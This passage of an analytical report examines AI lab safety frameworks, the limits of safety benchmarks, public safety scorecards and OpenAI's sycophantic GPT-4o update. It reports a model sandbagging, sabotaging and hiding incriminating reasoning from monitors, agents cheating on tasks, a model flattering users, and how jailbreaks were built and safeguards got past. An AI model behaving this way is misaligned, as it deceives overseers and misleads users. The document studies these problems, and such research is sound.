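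OpenAI reported that the slowdown was very costly and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure systems first, so that this research could resume before other projects. At least in the short term, OpenAI seems to have diverted resources from building models to protecting them. This is the opposite of displacement, although some safety research must have stopped until OpenAI moved it.

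Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is only a partial counterexample, because it lasted weeks rather than months and OpenAI could expect to release Astra at the end of it. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had been considering a pause that might last years, with no clear way to end it.

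OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. It had previously focused its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, the model before Astra, whether or not they have reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's response to another finding about Astra shows the difference a threshold makes. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, which is known as sandbagging, and sometimes carry out sabotage. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI disclosed all this when it released the model and wrote that it took the trend seriously and was still investigating.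 But its framework has no threshold for sandbagging, so the finding did not trigger any required safeguard. Somewhat reassuringly, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests.

### Who is responsible for catastrophic risk at OpenAI?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated this account without asking OpenAI for comment, then added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

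The two sides disagree more about what to call the reorganisation than about what happened. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the reorganisation is poor evidence that OpenAI has cut its work on catastrophic risk.

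Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view. Jain may be able to provide one, and specialists who work closely with engineers may get problems fixed faster than a separate team could. But the subjects the spokesperson listed, cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, are the three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework. If that is how the company now divides the work, no one below the head of safety is clearly responsible for dangers outside those categories.

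## What do AI safety benchmarks measure and leave out?

Anthropic and OpenAI relied partly on their own tests to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Researchers have also published hundreds of safety benchmarks that anyone can run, and labs often report the scores when they release a model. A lab that depends on these benchmarks will miss whatever they leave out.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

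Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with a safety term such as "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming". They analysed the benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which happened after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good at finding recurring flaws, but the sample is not random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to safety benchmarks in general.

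Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, tested for harms that researchers already understood, for example by trying a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new versions of a known problem, such as by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Five tested for faults that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers usually ignored, such as a model's tendency to do worse on data unlike its training data. Only two looked for harms that nobody had anticipated. The SaferAI study found a similar gap in the labs' safety frameworks.

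Scoring was also crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the scale.

It was also hard to tell what a score meant for real users. To test for toxicity, a researcher might choose some prompts, collect a model's answers and have another model grade them. Each step makes the score a less direct measure of harm to people, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm users suffer. And 143 of the benchmarks tested only a single exchange, which cannot reveal harms that build up over a long conversation, such as manipulation.

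### Why a pass rate can rank models wrongly

Suppose a test has 500 prompts that provoke a model into insulting someone and 500 that ask for help making a poison. Two invented models get these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 50 | 10 |
| Useful answers about poison | 1 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 94.9% | 98% |
| Total harm, if one poison answer is as bad as 100 insults | 150 | 1,010 |

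A customer who compared pass rates would choose model B, although it is ten times as likely to help a poisoner.

Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by likelihood and severity, as engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment. To estimate likelihood, they multiply a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 85% of prompts about violence and extremism and 81% of those for sexual content, so it looked about equally safe on both. But sexual requests were more than seven times as common in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. By this estimate, the model would produce sexual content almost ten times as often as violent or extremist content.

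The same adjustment can reverse the ranking of models A and B again. Suppose that in a million real conversations, 10,000 users provoke an insult and 10 ask about poison. Model A would produce about 1,000 insults and 0.02 useful answers about poison, and model B about 200 insults and 0.2 useful answers. If a poison answer still counts as 100 insults, A's total is 1,002 and B's is 220, so B now looks safer. The two are equally harmful when

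1,000 + 0.02*s* = 200 + 0.2*s*,

where *s* is the number of insults that would be as bad as one poison answer. This gives an *s* of about 4,400. Many people would say that helping a poisoner is worse than 4,400 insults, but that is a moral judgement, and no test can supply it. The figure of 10 requests in a million would also be hard to estimate. Poisoners are rare and may keep trying until they succeed, so ordinary chat logs reveal little about them.

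Yu and colleagues also tried to put a price on copyright infringement. They imagined a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. About 1% of requests in WildChat were jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of the jailbreak attempts in a copyright test, about 0.2% of copyright complaints lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is about $31,600. The expected cost is therefore

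3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,600 ≈ $14,000 a year,

which they round to $10,000. Awards near the top of the usual range would raise it about a hundredfold. They had no data on how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they counted all of them, and the lawsuit rate comes from copyright complaints in general rather than complaints about chatbots. They offer the sum as an illustration of the method, and it is not reliable enough to be anything more.

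A harm estimate that includes how many people use a model measures the model's reach as well as its behavior. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each fell short of a good answer in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts. But they estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times as large, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want that figure, but it could mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

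Roel Dobbe argues that AI failures often come from complicated interactions between people, organisations and machines, and that probabilistic risk assessment may not suit such failures. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those industries use probabilistic estimates to compare risks roughly, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

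### How far measurements are from harm

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues examined the gap between measurements and harm in AI ethics research. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers and asked what part of an AI system each one assessed, what hazard it could reveal and what harm might follow.

A bank that uses AI to approve loans might accept 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, below the 0.8 minimum set by a common rule of thumb. This ratio measures a hazard, the unequal approval rate, but not the harm, which is what happens to people who needed a loan and did not get one.

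Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust accounted for about 90% of the measures, and none covered political and civic harms or violence that technology makes easier. This pattern fits the idea that people study the harms they can measure, although they could also have developed measures for harms they were already studying. The main search ended in August 2023, so it missed most tests of recent chatbots and agents.

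About 57% of the measures examined the model and 43% its output, while only a quarter examined how people interact with that output. Many harms may arise in those interactions. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites earlier findings that 69% of real-world AI harms occurred in interactions between people and AI, while under 10% of safety evaluations dealt with such interactions. However, the two figures come from different studies and may rest on different definitions of an interaction.

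### What published papers can show about labs

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about AI safety, and 93.8% of those relied on automated metrics. Only 0.8% drew on deployed systems, and 1.1% included studies of people, compared with 10.5% of papers on AI ethics.

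The survey is mainly about racial harm. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The counts are low partly because Silva adopted the narrow definition of safety in the labs' frameworks and classified most research on social bias as ethics. But Silva also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of category, and only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This is some evidence that researchers have redefined safety, though it does not show that measurement caused the change.

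These counts are a poor guide to what labs do. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about deception, controlling untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Labs clearly do worry about biological weapons, but they publish much of this work in their own reports, which Silva did not include. The survey also left out workshops and the special conference tracks for benchmarks, and it may have missed small human studies that papers describe but their abstracts don't mention.

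Publication counts are better evidence about researchers. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and their number grew from 318 to 1,213, which suggests that safety research didn't displace ethics research overall. However, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences.

### Safetywashing

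A benchmark can cover an important subject and still mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check for this. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most from one model to another. A model's capability score was

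*c* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub>,

where each *b* is the model's score on one benchmark and each *w* is the weight of that benchmark. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, it captured about 78%.

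Ren and colleagues then tested whether each safety benchmark put the models in the same order as the capability score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

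They expressed the correlations as percentages and treated anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, which grades a model's conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so these two tests of "alignment" were about as closely related to capability as another capability test would be. Both reward answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. Their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that around half of all the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability.

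A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Some safety problems may shrink as models improve. Newer models also tend to have had more safety training as well as being more capable, so both scores can rise together without one causing the other. But if a lab cites a better score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, readers cannot tell whether the lab did anything except build a more capable model. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

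### What researchers have found since

Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly. This may be because some benchmarks are invalid, or because a word like "bias" covers several things.

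The most worrying case was BBQ, a test of bias that uses short stories. In one quoted by Yu and colleagues, a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model is asked which patient has had healthy habits. The story doesn't contain the answer, and careful reading is enough to recognize this. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on a reasoning test than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

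Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a simpler flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labelled everything unsafe would get

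2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

The choice of metric also affected whether R-Judge seemed to measure capability. Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A model could also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records but had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because Wang and colleagues used a version that does not distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it.

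Correlations like these need many models to be reliable. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Measuring what a model adds

Researchers can study what people can do with a model's answers instead of grading the answers themselves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm when they add a model to ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers would compare people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 10% succeed without the model and 50% succeed with it, the ratio is 5.

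The labs' biological thresholds describe meaningful help for a novice, and this is much closer to that than a benchmark score is. But the ratio doesn't show how many people succeed without the model. A rise from 10% to 50% and a rise from 1% to 5% both give a ratio of 5, although the first adds 40 successes per 100 people and the second adds only 4. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, though, the group without the model could easily have no successes by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, the chance that none of ten unaided participants succeeds is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

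Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for problems that include small samples and missing control groups. Larger samples would help, but volunteers would still have to do a harmless task as a proxy for making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues would first check that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Their suggested standard is modest, since a proxy could pass by explaining just over a quarter of the variation.

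Vaccaro and colleagues suggest keeping up with new models by using past trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run new trials as spot checks or when the estimate looks worrying. This would save time, but any flaws in the benchmarks would carry over into the estimates.

### Do benchmarks steer labs or researchers?

These flaws could distort what labs treat as risk if labs base decisions on public benchmarks. Interviews suggest that many practitioners do not rely on the benchmarks that heavily. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight in research, eight in product and three in policy. The researchers often accepted a better score as sufficient evidence, and one said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark would not get published. Those in product and policy used benchmarks to compare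 models but usually wanted other evidence before making an important decision.

A bad score mattered more than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer said he had never seen anyone base a decision to launch a product on a benchmark. Another participant, who worked on safety, could not use public benchmarks because his company had its own policy on what counted as safe.

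For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Participants from industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. Some participants did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published, and one thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

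This looks like decoupling, but samples of 19 and five are small, and neither study shows how many participants worked at frontier labs. Hardy and colleagues also asked about benchmarks of every kind, including tests of speech recognition. And a company that ignores public scores may still use its internal scores to decide which problems get attention. OpenAI took ExploitBench seriously enough to build a new version of it before deciding whether Astra was Critical.

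Public benchmarks probably influence researchers more than they influence labs. Researchers need results that reviewers can compare with earlier work, and one participant told Hardy and colleagues that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. Benchmarks could still affect labs later, because labs hire some of these researchers and can adopt their tests. A harm without a benchmark might therefore get less attention even at a company that never bases a decision on a public score. Researchers could test this by checking whether labs started working on a harm soon after someone published a benchmark for it, in cases where no new incident or law could explain the timing.

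Practitioners prefer red-teaming and user feedback, which can reveal more than a fixed benchmark does. A red-teamer may try something that no benchmark designer thought of, and users complain about problems that nobody was testing for. But companies rarely share their internal evaluations, so outsiders cannot check whether those evaluations cover the harms that public benchmarks miss.

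## Do public scorecards change what labs do?

Outsiders who cannot see a lab's internal evaluations can still grade what it publishes and test the models it sells. Several organisations publish such results as scorecards, hoping that a bad result will push a company to improve. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Reputational pressure was the only power U.S. News had over law schools, and it was enough to change how they spent their money.

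### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected the evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

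| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
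| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety here means a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance covers the company's legal structure and whistleblower protections.

Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain. A reviewer who thought military contracts mattered more than watermarks on AI-generated images could give the contracts more weight, but readers cannot tell which reviewers did, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and then averages the six domains with equal weight.

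A small change in score can change a lab's letter grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. Between those dates, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators, so we can infer almost nothing about OpenAI from the 0.03 drop.

### Anthropic's first place and its military work

One new indicator covers military use of AI. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models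 without restriction, and lost a contract as a result.

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interviewed Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index. She pointed out that Anthropic's red lines rule out certain uses (fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance) rather than particular outcomes. A model could contribute to a disastrous mistake without crossing them.

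Anthropic still received the highest grade of any company for current harms, and a better one than in December. The controversy barely affected its overall position, partly because military use is only one of nine indicators in that domain. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, military use would make up 1/9 × 1/6, or 1/54, of the total, and changing Anthropic's mark on it from an A to an F would lower the overall score by 4/54, or 0.07. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38. Even if every reviewer had failed Anthropic on the whole domain, its score would have dropped only to about 2.2, just behind OpenAI's.

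The ranking could still be right, since Anthropic may well have the best safety practices overall. But the total score is of little use to a reader who thinks involvement in a strike on a school outweighs any amount of good documentation. A scorecard for AI companies could treat some failures as disqualifying, as the English hospital ratings did with missed key targets, if its makers were willing to say which ones. They would also need comparable evidence for each company. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also abandoned earlier bans on it.

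The Future of Life Institute concedes in its full report that its grades for current harms probably understate the problem. The grades depend on benchmarks and documented incidents, and neither is a good measure of the concentration of power or the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute could not assess it, and a lab could greatly improve that protection without improving its grade.

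On the other hand, a scorecard can draw attention to something because nobody has measured it. The institute added indicators for military use and serious incidents, which the labs' own capability thresholds mostly leave out. Its reviewers also complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, and that none had run trials of how much its flagship model helped people cause harm.

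### What counts as safety when graders test the models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards. Its staff broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons.

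FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the cost of jailbreaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. An attacker could spend $58 to develop a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject, or $24 to develop one that worked only for cyberattacks. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

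These prices assume an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's software. An expert could probably find many more ways in, and FAR.AI warns that passing does not certify a model as secure. A government test in the same year supports this warning. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all initially refused undercover testers from GAO, the congressional audit agency, but then gave them information the testers considered usable for planning attacks.

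The security company Gray Swan does not condense its results into one grade. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, which cover nine kinds of risk, including manipulation and loss of control. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 tries on Astra, because

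1 − 0.986<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.51,

and after only 12 tries on Neon. But one success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, so a model could look strong by FAR.AI's measure while occasionally letting a dangerous answer through.

Gray Swan also counts cheating as a safety problem. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat to complete them. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Neon in 8%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 18.6%. A jailbreak test would miss this because no attacker is involved.

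On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index penalises excessive caution because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

The weights in a scorecard can decide how models rank. Suppose model X refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a weighted average where refusals count twice as much as answers, X scores 88.7 and Y scores 91.7. If refusals count four times as much, X scores 92.4 and Y scores 91.

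Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its Safety Index to harms that almost everyone condemns. It deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This is a clear case of selection, although these subjects were left out more because people disagree about the right answer than because they are hard to count. The company says it plans to add them later. Until then, a buyer who sees only the name "Safety Index" may assume that it already covers them.

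### Would the scorecards rank the same models alike?

The model tests cover different releases, so their results aren't directly comparable. At the developer level, OpenAI ranks above Google in the AI Safety Index, on FAR.AI's leaderboard and in Gray Swan's November results on chemical and biological weapons, but the size of the gap varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave both companies a C, while FAR.AI's results put Google's model much closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's.

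Other rankings order the companies differently. In May 2026, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a monthly index from the security company F5, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scores between 73 and 78. Two months later, the AI Safety Index placed OpenAI second and Alibaba Cloud sixth. In F5's May update, the three Qwen3.5 scores had fallen by 10 to 18 points since the previous one. A named model does not normally change after release, so F5 had probably changed its attacks, and a company's models could have dropped down the list even if the company had done nothing.

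Strong filters could also help a model on FAR.AI's leaderboard but hurt it in Artificial Analysis's index if they blocked many harmless requests. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the separate safety filters a company might run alongside them. That is a reasonable way to judge what a determined criminal could do, but a business that runs the same model behind good filters might get quite different results.

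### Have labs responded to their grades?

Companies have clearly responded to the Future of Life Institute's requests for information. In July 2025, the institute announced its results under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google DeepMind completed the next survey, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, credited the company for this. The same edition urged Meta to answer. Meta did so in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI had answered in 2025 but did not in 2026, and it fell from fourth to seventh.

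Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, it could add at most about 0.07 to a company's overall score, though the answers may also give reviewers evidence for other grades. Meta's score rose by 0.22, but the company had also published a more detailed safety framework and done more testing. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so Meta might have done this work without any scorecard.

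Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblower policy is a more substantial change that the scorecard may have influenced. By December 2025, the company had shared details with the institute and promised to publish the policy. It had published it by June 2026, when OpenAI was the only other company of the nine with a published policy. The institute's survey includes 16 questions about whistleblowing, and answering them may have prompted Anthropic to act. But the timing also fits California's Senate Bill 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies and took effect in January 2026.

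More demanding advice had less effect. In December 2025, the institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their capability thresholds measurable. In July 2026, it gave all three essentially the same advice again.

The index also did little to penalise companies for breaking promises. The institute found that four companies had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some of their grades for safety frameworks rose and others fell.

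| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | −0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | +0.22 |

Some of these changes predate the December edition. OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards to those of competitors in April 2025, so its December grade may already have reflected this. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, between the two editions, and its grade for frameworks went up. One reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also praised the new policy's detail and its provision for outside reviews, which apparently outweighed the lost promise. Anthropic said it made the change because a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. Its overall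 grade fell by only 0.01, so it had no reason to reconsider on account of the scorecard.

FAR.AI's leaderboard can't have produced the strong safeguards that FAR.AI found, either. FAR.AI attributes them to more than a year of steady investment, so the work began before the leaderboard existed. According to Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic's own threshold for weapons-related risks drove this work at the company. There is therefore better evidence that an internal threshold changed a lab's safeguards than that a public ranking did.

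The leaderboard's influence should be easier to judge once xAI and Google have replaced the models that failed. Researchers could then run the original attacks on the replacements, and on new models from developers that FAR.AI did not name. If xAI and Google improved much more than the others, the publicity would be a likely cause.

### Why law schools found their ranking harder to ignore

| | Law schools | AI labs |
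|---|---|---|
| Who ranks them | One magazine with no serious rival | Several organisations with different definitions of safety |
| Effect of a small change in score | Could move a school ten places | Rarely changes the order of the top four |
| Who might act on the result | Applicants, employers, alumni, trustees | Customers, recruits, investors, governments |
| Source of the data | Figures that schools had to report | Mostly what companies choose to disclose |

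AI companies are in a position more like that of business schools, because a developer with a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute can promote a benchmark where its model does well.

Customers also have less reason to care about safety grades. A student who picks a bad law school suffers for it, but a business that buys an easily jailbroken model loses little if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. The trade publication eWEEK wrote in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the grades raised questions about how AI vendors govern themselves. A company choosing a supplier might consider this, but it will also care about price and how well the model works.

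A poor ranking can still damage a company's reputation, and fear of such damage was enough to make the hospitals in Wisconsin act. This pressure depends on whether people respect the grader. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) argues that grades are most likely to start a "race to the top" if they are public and people see them as legitimate.

Each grader could be suspected of bias. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, so a company can dismiss a bad grade as politics. Artificial Analysis chose its first set of harms with help from industry partners, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which develop AI models themselves. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees,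 all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. A new standard requires evaluators to publish such ties, which at least lets readers judge them.

Governments could give a scorecard more force by refusing to buy models that fail it. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards and suggests using it in public procurement. Under such a rule, a developer whose safeguards were broken for $58 could lose government contracts. But the standard includes only defences that some developers already use, so it would push the weakest companies to catch up without requiring the leaders to improve.

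Better evidence would probably require either laws that make companies report comparable data, as law schools must, or auditors with access to confidential records. Higher stakes would also give companies more reason to game the result. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks secret and Gray Swan does not publish its test questions, much as Bevan and Hood wanted officials to keep hospital inspections unpredictable. Secrecy can protect tests of models from gaming, but not grades for written policies.

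## Which harms did the labs' own tests miss, and why?

Companies publish little about their internal tests, but a product failure can reveal what those tests missed. The best-documented example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained its mistake in unusual detail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

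### How the update became sycophantic

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers, and the model learns to write answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Adding such a signal can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If approval makes up 40%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours the flattering answer.

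OpenAI believes something similar happened with GPT-4o. It had also made changes involving memory and newer data, and each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### Why OpenAI released it

Engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In trials with some of ChatGPT's users, the best performer was a version known internally as HH. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI then had four kinds of evidence about HH:

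| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of usefulness and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best versions |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | What the model was like to talk to | Some thought it felt slightly off |

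None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks ten days before the release, but a test of how well a model argues would probably have missed sycophancy.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts objected. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly part of the experts' hands-on testing, and that some of them were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the team had identified the problem, and managers overruled a more specific concern than the one OpenAI describes.

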